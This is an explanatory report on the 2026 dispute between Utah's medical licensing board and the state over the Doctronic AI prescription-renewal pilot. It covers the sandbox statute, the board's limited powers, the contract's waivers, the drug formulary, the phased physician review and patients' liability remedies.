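# The dispute between Utah's medical licensing board and the state over the Doctronic AI prescription-renewal pilot

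## Who regulates medicine and AI in Utah

Under an agreement that runs from October 2025, Utah temporarily waives some state rules so that an artificial intelligence (AI) system from the company Doctronic can take part in renewing patients' prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board, whose fourteen clinicians and public members advise the state on licensing and disciplining physicians, says it learned of the pilot only after launch. On 20 April 2026, eleven members signed a letter recommending that the pilot be suspended immediately. The heads of the two agencies behind the agreement refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and reminded the members that the board serves "in an advisory capacity".

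By July the national press was covering the dispute. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) described a vigorous debate about AI's place in health care. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) called Utah the first American state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. That description fits the plan's later stages better than Phase One, in which a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.

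The licensing statutes in Title 58 of the Utah Code and an AI statute that the legislature passed in 2024 govern what each side could lawfully do. The two bodies of law developed separately.

### The Commerce Department and the bodies inside it

All three public bodies in the dispute are part of the Utah Department of Commerce (the Commerce Department), whose executive director was Margaret Busse when the board's letter arrived.

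The licensing division, formally the Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL), issues and enforces licences for doctors and many other occupations. Its powers come from *Division Administration*, the opening part of Title 58 of the Utah Code. It writes rules, investigates complaints, revokes licences, issues cease-and-desist orders and seeks court injunctions. The executive director appoints the division's director with the governor's approval, and the director serves at the governor's pleasure. Mark Steinagel was the division's director in April 2026.

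The AI office, formally the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP), is much younger. Governor Spencer Cox signed the bill that created it on 13 March 2024, according to the bill history in the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024). StateScoop's *Utah opens AI policy office, learning lab* reported that the office began work that May and opened to the public in the summer, to offer businesses temporary relief from rules that might hold AI back. The executive director of the Commerce Department also appoints the office's director. Zach Boyd, director since the launch, told Government Technology in *Utah AI Policy Office Director* that legislators had created "a sandbox authority for us so we can temporarily relax laws". Such programmes are usually called regulatory sandboxes. The office started with mental health and an agreement with the company ElizaChat.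 By October 2026, Doctronic was one of four medical pilots, alongside Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

The medical board is the third body, and the Utah Public Notice Website's *Medical Licensing Board Details* places it under the licensing division. According to utahlexgraph's *Division of Professional Licensing Act*, an unofficial copy of the chapter, the executive director of the Commerce Department, not the division's director, appoints board members after considering recommendations from the profession, and the governor confirms or rejects each appointment. Members serve four-year terms, at most two in a row, and receive expenses but no pay. The division's director may remove a member, with the executive director's approval, for neglecting the duties of the seat, for unlawful or unprofessional conduct, or for letting a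 required licence lapse, but the listed grounds do not include disagreeing with the department.

The same executive director picks the head of the AI office, the head of the licensing division, and the members of the medical board. The governor must approve the choice of division head and confirm the board members. Doctronic, a private company, is under contract with the AI office and the licensing division, but not with the board.

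### What a renewal is, and why it takes a licence

A prescription covers a set quantity of a drug, often with a number of refills that a pharmacist may dispense without further approval. When those run out, somebody has to decide whether the patient should stay on the drug. A renewal authorises a further supply of a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. News reports often call this a refill, as does the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the pilot, Doctronic's system may renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for drugs that a patient already takes for certain chronic conditions. A licensed physician must prescribe any new drug or change in dose or frequency.

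Under Utah's Medical Practice Act (Title 58, Chapter 67), prescribing for a patient's ailment counts as practising medicine, which requires a licence. Renewing a drug that somebody else chose still takes clinical judgement, because a drug that suited a patient last year may be wrong now if she has started taking another medicine or developed a side effect. In the letter from the Utah Department of Commerce, Steinagel and Boyd wrote that the system must verify the medication, screen for new side effects, look for interactions, confirm allergies, and ask whether the treatment still works each time. These judgements are often easy, but licensing ties them to a person whose training the state has examined and whose right to practise it can take away.

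The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), known as S.B. 149, requires people in regulated occupations to disclose prominently when a client is dealing with generative AI. Nothing in that section lets anyone provide the services of a regulated occupation through generative AI without meeting the occupation's requirements. A company that wants software to renew prescriptions on its own therefore needs a change in the law or an exemption from it.

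The pilots still involve licensed physicians. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that every prescription carries a physician's name, and that a physician approves it either directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the system. When a physician approves through a protocol, he or she is responsible for renewals that he or she may not have seen before they reached the pharmacy.

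### What the medical board may do

The Utah Medical Board had fifteen seats under state law as of January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 58. Occupations and Professions § 58-67-201. Board* (2025). Seven are for physicians and surgeons, two for osteopathic physicians (who hold a DO degree instead of an MD), one for a psychiatrist who has worked with a physician assistant, three for physician assistants and two for members of the public. The board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 19 March list only fourteen people. Nine are physicians, one fewer than the law provides for, so one physician's seat was apparently empty a month before the letter.

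The board was formed by a recent merger. A substitute bill, the Utah Legislature's *Boards and Commissions Modifications* (2024), renamed the Physicians Licensing Board and merged the boards for osteopaths and physician assistants into it, effective October 2024. The board's current name and membership match the bill.

Its general duties are those of nearly every licensing board in the state. FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 58. Occupations and Professions § 58-1-202. Boards* (2025) lists six:

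- recommending rules and changes in the law to the division's director;
- recommending policy and budget matters to the director;
- approving and establishing the passing score for applicants' examinations;
- screening applicants and recommending, in writing, whether to license them;
- helping the director to set standards for supervising trainees;
- presiding over disciplinary hearings and issuing recommended orders, when the director so designates.

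The board sets the examination score, but in its other five duties it only recommends or assists, and someone else decides. Boards may also tell the appropriate legislative committee whether they support a change to a licensing act, but under the same section, the legislature does not need a board's approval to amend one.

A neighbouring section, 58-1-203, gives the board a stronger role. It lists seven tasks that the division must perform "with the collaboration and assistance" of the relevant board, according to the text on utahlexgraph. These include prescribing the qualifications for a licence and adding by rule to the definition of unprofessional conduct. If the division wanted a standing rule on when a physician may sign a renewal that software has issued, it would almost certainly have to follow this section. An agreement with a single company can have a similar practical effect for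 that company through a separate procedure in the AI statute, which does not mention licensing boards.

Discipline is where the board comes closest to deciding anything. Utah Code section 58-1-109 lays out the sequence for a formal case against, say, a doctor accused of misconduct:

1. Unless the director specifies otherwise, the board sits as fact-finder at the evidentiary hearing. The director may choose an odd number of its members to sit for it.
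2. When the hearing closes, the board (or whoever sat) issues a recommended order.
3. The director affirms, modifies or rejects that order, and must consult the people who issued it before changing or rejecting it.
4. If the director neither issues a final order nor starts further fact-finding within 20 days, the recommended order becomes final.
5. If the director changes or rejects the order, two-thirds of all the board's members may vote to petition the executive director of the Commerce Department for a review. The executive director's decision is then final for the division.

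The Utah Public Notice Website listed two hearings before the board for September and October 2026, one for an osteopathic physician and one for a physician assistant.

### Is the board "advisory"?

Steinagel and Boyd used the word without citing a section, and it appears in neither of the sections that set out the board's membership and duties. A few features of the statute suggest that the board does more than advise. The board sets the passing score, and its recommended orders can become final if the director does not respond. Legislators also wrote that the board "shall regulate" osteopathic physicians, physician assistants and anaesthesiologist assistants.

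These features give the board limited authority. "Shall regulate" does not empower it to issue orders, licences or rules, which remain the division's job. The phrase most likely reflects the 2024 merger, since it names the professions added to the physicians the board already covered. The other two features do let the board make decisions, but only about examinations and individual licensees. A demand to suspend a pilot fits most naturally under the board's duty to recommend policy to the director, who may reject the recommendation.

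Elsewhere in the chapter, legislators plainly expected the division to overrule boards sometimes. When the division licenses people who trained or practised in another jurisdiction, it must publish an annual report listing each time the board disagreed with its judgement of their credentials, according to utahlexgraph. The board cannot veto these decisions, but its disagreements are made public.

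The state was therefore right on the main point, because the board could not order a halt and its recommendation did not bind the licensing division. But the board has a larger role in its usual business than "advisory" suggests. Before the division takes emergency action against one licensed professional, Utah Code section 58-1-108 requires it to review the plan with at least three licensees appointed by the board's chair. The division must also consult the board before overruling it in a disciplinary case, and the board can petition the executive director, who outranks the division's director. Such a petition needs ten votes, whether the board is counted as having fourteen members or fifteen. Eleven people signed the April letter. A formal vote of that size could have sent a case about one doctor's licence to the executive director, but the board has no such route for a pilot.

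The AI office's job includes recommending legislation. The board gets a formal opportunity to comment only if a pilot leads the office to propose a change to the Medical Practice Act. The board may then tell legislators what it thinks of the change, but the pilot would already have supplied most of the evidence.

### How the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act works

The AI office gets its powers from a different title of the Utah Code, Title 13, which covers commerce and trade. Chapter 72 of that title is the *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), which legislators enacted through S.B. 149 and amended in 2026. The act's main tool is the regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that relaxes or waives specified state rules for one company and one product for a limited period.

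Anyone who uses AI in the state, or wants to, may apply. Applicants can work in any field, though the office says clinical uses dominate because medicine is so heavily regulated. An applicant must show that it has the technical skill to run the system responsibly and enough money to meet its obligations during testing. It must also have an effective plan for monitoring and reducing risks, and must limit the test's scale, scope and duration based on a risk assessment. Finally, the technology must offer potential substantial benefits to consumers that "may outweigh" the identified risks, but the applicant does not have to prove that they do.

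The AI office may consult agencies and outside experts when it judges whether an applicant is eligible, but it must consult the "relevant agencies" when it settles the terms of an agreement. For a medical product, the obvious relevant agency is the licensing division, which enforces the licensing laws.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot grant relief alone. The company, the office and the head of the relevant agency must all sign the agreement, and the office states that no pilot goes ahead without that agency's approval. This allows the profession's regulator to check the sandbox's promoter, but the check may be weak because both state signatories owe their posts to the same executive director.

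An agreement must specify the limits on the system's use, the safeguards, the relief granted, what the company must tell consumers, and what it must report so that the office can audit it. Every legal requirement that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify stays in force. Signing an agreement does not imply state endorsement, and the state accepts no liability for the results. According to the office, a patient could still bring a malpractice claim against the company or the physician.

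The first term may last up to 12 months. A company may request a 12-month extension at least 30 days before the term ends, and the office may grant two, for a maximum of three years. Section 13-72-403 gives the decision on extensions to the office alone, and the Act states no role in it for the agency head who had to sign at the start.

While an agreement is in force, the office must regularly audit the company's use of the system. It may also end the agreement "at any time and for any reason", and the company has no property right that would prevent this. Steinagel and Boyd claimed that the office had "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. The law lets the office cancel even without a missed benchmark, so it could have granted the board's request the day it arrived. Its power to modify is less clear, because the law has no clause on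 amending an agreement mid-term, and one would ordinarily expect a three-party contract to need the consent of all three unless its terms provide otherwise. The Doctronic agreement has nonetheless changed since it was signed. The office lists a stricter test for leaving Phase One and the removal of two drugs from the formulary, the list of drugs that the system may renew.

### What the legislature changed in 2026

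Older and newer accounts of the dispute may cite different section numbers for the same provisions. S.B. 149 numbered the chapter 13-70, but it then appeared in the code as 13-72. H.B. 320, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), moved section 302 (the agreements) to 401, section 303 (eligibility) to 402 and section 305 (duration) to 403. Section 301, on the office's research programme, kept its number. The bill took effect on 6 May 2026, about seven months after the Doctronic agreement began and fifteen days after the state refused to suspend it, so both events fall under the 2024 text.

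Several of the changes bear directly on the pilot.

Legislators added the duty to audit. In 2024 they had only allowed the office to set extra cybersecurity audits for products it considered higher risk. Until May 2026, the office had no general statutory duty to audit, and its scrutiny of Doctronic relied on the contract and the company's monthly reports.

Lawmakers also repealed section 304, which required a company to keep records and to report immediately to the office any incident that harmed consumers, breached privacy or involved unauthorised use of data. The amended chapter does not replace the duty of immediate reporting, so a company now has to make such reports only if an agreement or an office rule requires them. This looks like a poor trade for a medical pilot, even with audits in return, because audits happen at intervals and harm to a patient should be investigated immediately.

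An agreement can now be extended twice instead of once, which raises its maximum length from two years to three. Agreements previously had to include limits on the number and type of users and on geography, but these limits are now only examples of what an agreement may include.

H.B. 320 also changed the definition of the agreement. In 2024 legislators had defined regulatory mitigation as restitution, periods for curing a violation, reduced fines and "other terms" tailored to the technology. That wording was awkward for the state because it reads like leniency in enforcement and does not obviously cover permission to do what a licensing law forbids. The state could fairly answer that the same act kept a company bound by every requirement not "expressly waived or modified" in its agreement, a phrase that makes little sense unless agreements can waive requirements. H.B. 320 removed the doubt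 for the future with a definition under which an agreement "permits a participant to use or deploy" AI despite a law or rule that might impede it.

H.B. 320 may have expanded the medical board's role, though the change was not aimed at the board. The 2024 act left "agency" undefined. H.B. 320 adopted the definition used in the state's administrative procedure law. Utah Code's *Definitions* for that law says an agency "means a board, commission, department, division" or other administrative unit of the state, which includes the medical board. If the board is also a "relevant" agency for a prescribing pilot, then since May 2026 the AI office has had to consult it on the terms of any new agreement. The office comes close to accepting this in its public answers, where it responds to a question about the role of licensing boards by citing the duty to consult relevant agencies.

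The board probably could not insist on signing an agreement under H.B. 320. The bill also replaced the signatures of "relevant agencies" with those of "relevant agency heads", and the borrowed definition of an agency head includes a body of individuals who hold an agency's ultimate legal authority. But elsewhere in the act an agreement needs only "a relevant agency", in the singular, and the licensing division clearly qualifies because it administers all of Title 58. The case for consulting the board is much stronger than the case for requiring its signature, and neither applies as far back as October 2025.

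Legislators first scheduled the act's repeal for 1 May 2025, then moved it to 1 July 2027 (Werner, 2024, *Utah Governor Signs Bill Establishing a Model AI Governance Framework*, updated February 2026). One extension would carry the Doctronic pilot past that date, and two would carry it to October 2028, so an extended pilot would need the legislature to renew the law that permits it.

### Who can do what to a pilot

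The table reflects the amended act. It lists the medical board only as an adviser because the act gives it no power to make decisions. The same reasoning would make advisers of the outside clinicians whom the AI office consults and the five-member panel of AI specialists that the Associated Press described in July 2026.

| Body | Approve | Amend | Audit | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI office | Yes, jointly with the head of the relevant agency; decides on extensions alone | Claims the power; no express clause in the act | Must audit regularly | Yes, at any time and for any reason |
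| Licensing division | Yes, jointly with the AI office | As a party to the agreement; no express clause in the act | No duty under the act; monitors the Doctronic pilot with the AI office | Cannot end an agreement under the act; can still discipline licensees |
| Executive director of the Commerce Department | No direct role; appoints the heads of both signing bodies | No direct role | No direct role | No direct role |
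| Medical board | Advises only | Advises only | Advises only; may review data at the state's invitation | Advises only |
| Legislature | Sets the conditions by statute | Can change the act | Receives the AI office's annual report | Can repeal the act or let it lapse |

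## October 2025: the agreement with Doctronic and its three review phases

Doctronic has run a free medical chatbot since September 2023 and also sells $39 video visits with licensed physicians. Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, a vascular surgeon at the University of California, San Francisco, founded the company, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that they chose Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox".

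Doctronic proposed to take over routine renewals. It argued that clinicians often renew a prescription without speaking to the patient, or after asking a standard set of questions, and that most Utah counties are short of primary care physicians. The state attached this proposal to the contract as Schedule B, which made Doctronic's own description of its safety checks the protocol it must follow.

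### The contract and its date

The state published the contract as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, though all three parties signed it. Boyd signed for the AI office on the afternoon of 23 October 2025, and Pavelle signed seven minutes later. The remaining signature date, 24 October, must be that of Steinagel of the licensing division. The contract takes effect on the date of the last signature, so its first 12-month term began on 24 October 2025. According to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, the state announced the agreement on 6 January 2026, more than ten weeks into the term.

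The word "Draft" on the agreement is probably a leftover, since the text has other uncorrected errors: one section's lettering skips from B to D, two citations to Title 58 are misnumbered as 59, and the words "Type text here" remain above the formulary. These errors don't make the contract less binding, but some of its loose wording matters more.

### The rules set aside

Schedule A permits Doctronic's system to authorise a pharmacist licensed in Utah to renew a Utah resident's verified prescription. The licensing division also promises not to enforce certain rules. The state probably wanted both the permission and the promise because the 2024 act defined regulatory mitigation mostly as leniency.

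The main rules come from Utah Code's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct* (2024), which applies to every profession in Title 58, and from the licensing division's rules in the Utah Administrative Code. The "named prescriber" in the table is the clinician whose name goes on the renewal.

| Rule | What it ordinarily does | Who gets relief |
|---|---|---|
| Utah Code 58-1-501(1) | Forbids practising without a licence, prescribing without authority, and letting somebody else use one's licence | Doctronic and the named prescriber |
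| Rule R156-1-501(2)(b) | Forbids practising through a business that lacks a required licence | Doctronic and the named prescriber |
| Utah Code 58-1-501(2) | Defines unprofessional conduct, including gross negligence and prescribing on too little information | The named prescriber |
| Seven further conduct sections of Title 58 | Add rules for nurses, mental health professionals, psychologists, physicians, osteopathic physicians, physician assistants and naturopaths | The named prescriber |
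| Utah Code 26B-4-704(6) and rule R156-1-602 | Let the division enforce telehealth law, and add rules on consent, identity and choice of provider | Doctronic, if its system meets a modified set of telehealth duties |

The telehealth duties needed rewriting because Utah Code's *Scope of telehealth practice* (2023) assumes that a licensed provider is at the other end of the line. Schedule A treats the software as if it were that provider and makes these exceptions:

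- **Diagnosis and history.** A provider must form a relationship with the patient, show credentials, and take a documented history before prescribing. Doctronic's system complies if it follows the steps in Schedule B.
- **Questionnaires.** A provider may not prescribe solely from an online questionnaire, an email or a history that the patient supplies. Again, following Schedule B counts as compliance.
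- **Local care.** A provider must know the medical resources available, including emergency services near the patient. The system complies if it follows its escalation rules.
- **Records.** The system need not create, keep or give patients a medical record.
- **Licence.** The ban on offering telehealth without an active licence does not apply.

The rule on questionnaires is the most directly relevant to a chatbot. The state could respond that the system does not rely on the patient's answers alone, because it also checks a pharmacy database.

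Other telehealth duties still apply. The system must meet the same standards of practice as care in a clinic, and somebody must be available for follow-up. If the patient has a regular provider, that provider should receive a record or report within two weeks unless the patient objects. The reporting duty is somewhat at odds with the exemption from keeping records.

The relief covers only renewals under Schedule B. If Doctronic breaks the agreement's terms, it loses the promise on unlawful conduct. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, described the arrangement in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) as an agreement not to enforce unprofessional-conduct laws against the developer if it keeps to the contract. Schedule A also sets aside the ban on unlicensed practice and protects individual clinicians.

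### What stays in force

The contract repeats the act's rule that Doctronic must follow any law that has not been waived, and extends it to changes in the law during the term. It specifically mentions privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws. Doctronic must follow the state's data policies as if it were a government body, and it may not sell users' data or use it for advertising, even after removing names. The company is also responsible for obtaining any other federal, state or local permits it needs.

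Patients keep every legal remedy against Doctronic, as do the State of Utah and all its subdivisions except the licensing division. This leaves a small gap in Doctronic's protection, because practising without a licence can be a crime and no prosecutor signed the agreement. However, the permission in Schedule A would probably defeat such a charge.

### Who can change or end the agreement

The act has no clause on amending an agreement mid-term, but the contract mostly covers this. The AI office's director may amend Schedule B in writing after consulting the licensing division, and Schedule B contains the phases, the case counts and the escalation rules. The office may also require further safeguards, or release Doctronic in writing from its obligations. Any other change needs a document signed by "both Parties", although the contract has three parties.

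Steinagel and Boyd's later claim of "absolute authority to modify" the pilot was therefore nearly right, at least for its safety protocol. But the same authority would let the office loosen the protocol without asking the medical board.

Doctronic and the AI office are equally free to end the agreement, but the contract gives the licensing division no right to end it. If Doctronic fails to meet an obligation, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the office finds the plan inadequate, the agreement becomes void and the division may enforce the law as usual.

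The contract allows only one extension, so the second that the amended act permits would apparently require a change to the contract as well.

The contract does not require anyone to consult the medical board. The phrase "state medical board" appears twice, both times in Doctronic's proposal. In the first passage, the company suggests that the pilot would let the board learn from experience and write suitable policies. In the second, it commits that the results of performance benchmarking "will be shared with the state medical board". This looks like a duty, since Doctronic must follow its proposal, but the contract sets no date for sharing the results and does not assign the task to anyone in particular.

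### One renewal from start to finish

Take a patient whose blood-pressure tablets are running out and who has no refills left. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, her request should go through these steps:

1. **Account and disclosure.** She opens a free account. Before the system discusses her prescription, Doctronic must give its name and contact details, tell her that she is dealing with generative AI, explain how it will use and share her data, and tell her how to complain to the AI office. She must acknowledge this notice.
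2. **Identity.** An outside company verifies who she is to a federal standard called IAL2, which calls for checks on identity documents. This is meant to stop people from collecting extra supplies through several accounts.
3. **Prescription.** She uploads a photograph of the bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to her identity. If it cannot, the system turns her away with an email address for technical support.
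4. **Pharmacy records.** The system queries Surescripts, a national network that carries prescription data, for anything more recent. If her doctor has since changed the dose, the case goes to a provider licensed in Utah.
5. **Clinical questions.** The system confirms the drug and how she takes it, why she takes it, whether it works, and whether she has side effects. It asks about other medicines and supplements, allergies, symptoms, new illnesses, and whether she has had the right laboratory tests.
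6. **Decision.** The system applies clinical guidelines to decide whether to renew. A complex case, conflicting information or a safety concern sends her to a physician, and she can ask for one herself at any point.
7. **Pharmacy.** An approved renewal goes to the pharmacy that she chose, after a physician's review if the pilot is in Phase One. It carries a notice that it came from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer it back to a Doctronic physician licensed in Utah.

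The system must log every decision point for later review. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, it uses a commercial database, First Data Bank, to screen for drug interactions. Pavelle told Fortune (2026) that the whole process almost always takes less than 30 minutes.

In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter described trying the service in Salt Lake City. The reporter asked for a normally eligible drug, was refused, and moved to a video chat with a doctor. The reporter had refilled the prescription recently and ultimately declined another refill. This is only one case, but the handover to a doctor worked as Schedule B describes.

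The early service departed from Schedule B on cost. The proposal promised users free identity verification. Medical Economics (2026) reported a charge of $4 per renewal, which Doctronic attributed to identity verification and retrieving medical records. The AI office had the power to allow this in writing.

Steps four and five have a more serious weakness. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but it does not reliably show laboratory results, blood-pressure readings or a doctor's reasons for stopping treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, acknowledged that this kind of information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is the work the pilot covers. If the patient's kidneys have begun to fail without her knowing, her answers and dispensing history may not reveal the problem. Schedule B has the system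 ask whether she completed her tests but does not require it to obtain the results.

### The formulary

Schedule C lists 192 drugs. Later accounts give 190 or 191. The schedule sorts them into nine classes:

| Class | Drugs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation and pain | 50 | ibuprofen, albuterol, prednisone |
| Cardiovascular | 42 | atorvastatin, lisinopril, metoprolol |
| Digestion and nutrition | 32 | omeprazole, ondansetron, vitamin E |
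| Mental health and brain health | 21 | sertraline, donepezil, rizatriptan |
| Women's health | 15 | oral contraceptives, estradiol, oxybutynin |
| Metabolic | 12 | metformin, levothyroxine, alendronate |
| Eye conditions | 8 | latanoprost, timolol |
| Men's health | 7 | finasteride, tamsulosin, sildenafil |
| Anticoagulants and antiplatelet drugs | 5 | apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel |

Doctronic drew up the list of drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, several Utah doctors and pharmacists then reviewed it with the licensing division, and before launch the company removed the drugs they considered too risky.

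Schedule B expressly excludes only controlled substances, which the law restricts because of their potential for abuse. In its May memorandum, the AI office added injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring to the exclusions. The list has no insulin or antibiotics, and it omits warfarin and lithium, which require regular blood tests. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that leaving out injectables was a deliberate safety decision.

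The exclusion of drugs that need laboratory monitoring does not cover every drug for which laboratory tests are relevant. The list includes metformin, five statins and levothyroxine, yet the same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, liver tests as relevant to statins, and thyroid tests as useful for renewal decisions generally. Schedule C gives only drug names and uses, without doses or forms. It includes medroxyprogesterone for contraception, which doctors normally give by injection.

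"Chronic conditions" is also a loose description, since the uses printed beside the drugs include fever, diarrhoea, and coughs and colds. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, a summary by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, puts medications for pain management among the exclusions, but the list has a class for inflammation and pain. The firm may have meant opioids, which are not on the list.

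Doctronic must also limit how many times a patient can renew each drug before seeing a clinician in person or by telehealth. The contract refers only to the accepted standard of care and doesn't specify a number.

### The three phases

Physicians' review becomes lighter as the number of patients grows. The table gives the original terms in Schedule B.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Measures |
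|---|---|---|---|
| Phase One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy | Share of requests approved, agreement rate, technical success |
| Phase Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the fact | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Phase Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | All of the above, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

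Phase Three also includes a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of performance and clinical outcomes. Because the pilot lasts 12 months, the annual review might never come due without an extension.

Schedule B clearly sets the first threshold at 250 patients in total, whatever they take. Many published accounts give a different one. Fortune reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals per medication category, and Medical Economics, Sheppard Mullin and Axios, which credited Politico, also gave the figure as 250 per drug class. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy confirms that the original count covered the whole pilot and that it later changed the rule to 250 in each medication group. The office describes the original figure as 250 prescriptions, not patients, which is a small discrepancy because one patient may renew several drugs.

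The press accounts may describe a stricter rule that Doctronic had already adopted voluntarily. If the groups match the nine classes in Schedule C, the difference is large, because physicians would have to check at least 2,250 renewals before all nine could advance.

Accounts of Phase Two also vary. Under the signed agreement, physicians must review every decision for another 1,000 patients before any sampling starts. But Oskowitz told Fortune that the company would sample 10% of cases once the first 250 were done, and Fierce Healthcare described the phase in similar terms. Schedule B sets no deadline for the Phase Two reviews, so in theory a physician could discover a bad renewal after the patient had finished the tablets.

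Schedule B lists the agreement rate as a benchmark but sets no minimum for any phase, and its other benchmarks have no numbers either. Under this wording, patient 251 would have entered Phase Two even if physicians had rejected the system's decision for 50 of the first 250 patients, unless the AI office stepped in. The Utah Department of Commerce wrote in its April 2026 letter that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before moving on, and the AI office says the move needs its approval. Both conditions are sensible, but neither appears in the original protocol. For its later pilots in diagnosis and treatment, the AI office describes a minimum agreement rate of 95% and no missed "hard stops", the rules that force a system to halt.

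Nor does the contract require the reviewing physicians to be independent of Doctronic, or to specialise in the condition they are reviewing.

The company's proposal gave one number, from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The AI's leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Pavelle and Oskowitz co-authored the study. Doctronic has since cited the 99.2% figure in connection with the renewal service, but the study tested a different task. An urgent-care clinician decides what to do about a new complaint, whereas a renewal depends on whether a long-standing treatment has become unsuitable without anyone noticing. The figure was a reason to run a trial, but it was a poor substitute for a standard that the AI had to meet to pass.

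### Reports to the state

Doctronic must report to the AI office every month. Each report must give the number of renewal requests the system accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and separate agreement rates for the two groups. Separate rates are useful because a wrong acceptance may give a patient an unsafe drug, while a wrong denial wastes time or interrupts treatment. The company must also include its physicians' observations, information on complaints, and excerpts from a random sample of cases with identifying details removed.

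The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months after the service went live. The page shows that the office and Doctronic soon agreed to narrow the first reports to core safety measures and leave economic and public health outcomes for later.

Doctronic must also report any complaint and any known adverse health outcome from a renewal, but the contract sets no deadline for doing so. Now that the legislature has repealed the duty to report immediately, the company could arguably wait for its next monthly report, unless the office has set a deadline elsewhere. A final report, due within 30 days of the agreement's end, must cover any harm to users, lawsuits and complaints.

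### The named physician, malpractice and insurance

Under Schedule A, the licensing division will not enforce the conduct rules against a provider who relies on Doctronic's system "solely by being the named prescriber" on a renewal and who does not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider.

Without this promise few doctors would accept the role in the later phases, because under the Utah Code anyone who breaks these conduct rules is strictly liable in the division's proceedings, regardless of intent. But the condition creates an awkward incentive to avoid talking to patients and pharmacists, since a physician who calls a patient about a symptom or takes a pharmacist's call may lose the protection. It is also unclear how far the promise covers a Phase One physician, who reviews each case and so does more than supply a name.

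The clause also narrows the medical board's disciplinary role, because no case will reach the board if the division has agreed not to bring one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that every clinical agreement names the responsible professionals and leaves their licensing standards "untouched", but Doctronic's agreement names no individual physician. The standards remain law, but the division has agreed not to enforce them against a physician who only supplies a name.

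Patients can still sue, but it is less certain whom they could hold responsible. Mello told Marketplace, in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind such a system bears the responsibility a signing doctor normally would.

In its terms of service, Doctronic asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its services create a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Under the agreement, no waiver by the state could remove patients' remedies, but the company was not expressly barred from asking patients to give them up. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause, denying the company the damages cap in renewal cases, and recognising a doctor–patient relationship for renewals.

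The signed contract requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources and to protect the AI office and the licensing division from any claims that arise from the pilot, but it does not require malpractice insurance. The company says it carries a malpractice policy covering the AI, and Sheppard Mullin described the cover as contractual. The AI office now says its agreements require companies either to buy insurance against AI-related malpractice or to self-insure by paying claims from their own funds. The October 2025 text contains no such term, and the office does not mention insurance in its public list of changes to Doctronic's contract. The office may have imposed the requirement separately, under its power to prescribe further safeguards.

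## December 2025 to March 2026: the launch without the medical board

The medical board met four weeks after the state signed its agreement with Doctronic and again nine days after the state announced it, but the pilot was not on the board's agenda until the next meeting, on 19 March 2026. By then the agreement had been in force for almost five months, and the service had been running for about three.

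| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23–24 October 2025 | The AI office, Doctronic and the licensing division sign the agreement |
| 20 November 2025 | The medical board meets; its minutes do not mention AI |
| December 2025 | The service goes live |
| 6 January 2026 | The state announces the pilot |
| 15 January 2026 | The medical board meets; its agenda has no item on AI |
| 19 March 2026 | The AI office discusses the pilot with the medical board |

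### From signature to announcement

The December date comes from Deseret News, which reported in January that the programme "went live in December" but gave no day. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried puts the launch in January, probably because the state announced it then. Doctronic says Utah authorised the system in December, but the parties had signed in October, so the company may mean the launch.

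The medical board also got a date wrong. In its April letter asking for a halt, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that the state and Doctronic "entered into an agreement" on 6 January. That was the day of the announcement, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement was signed on 23 and 24 October. The mistake is understandable because the state's press release gave no signing date. It also worked against the board, since the correct date shows that the state had 74 days to tell the board before telling the public.

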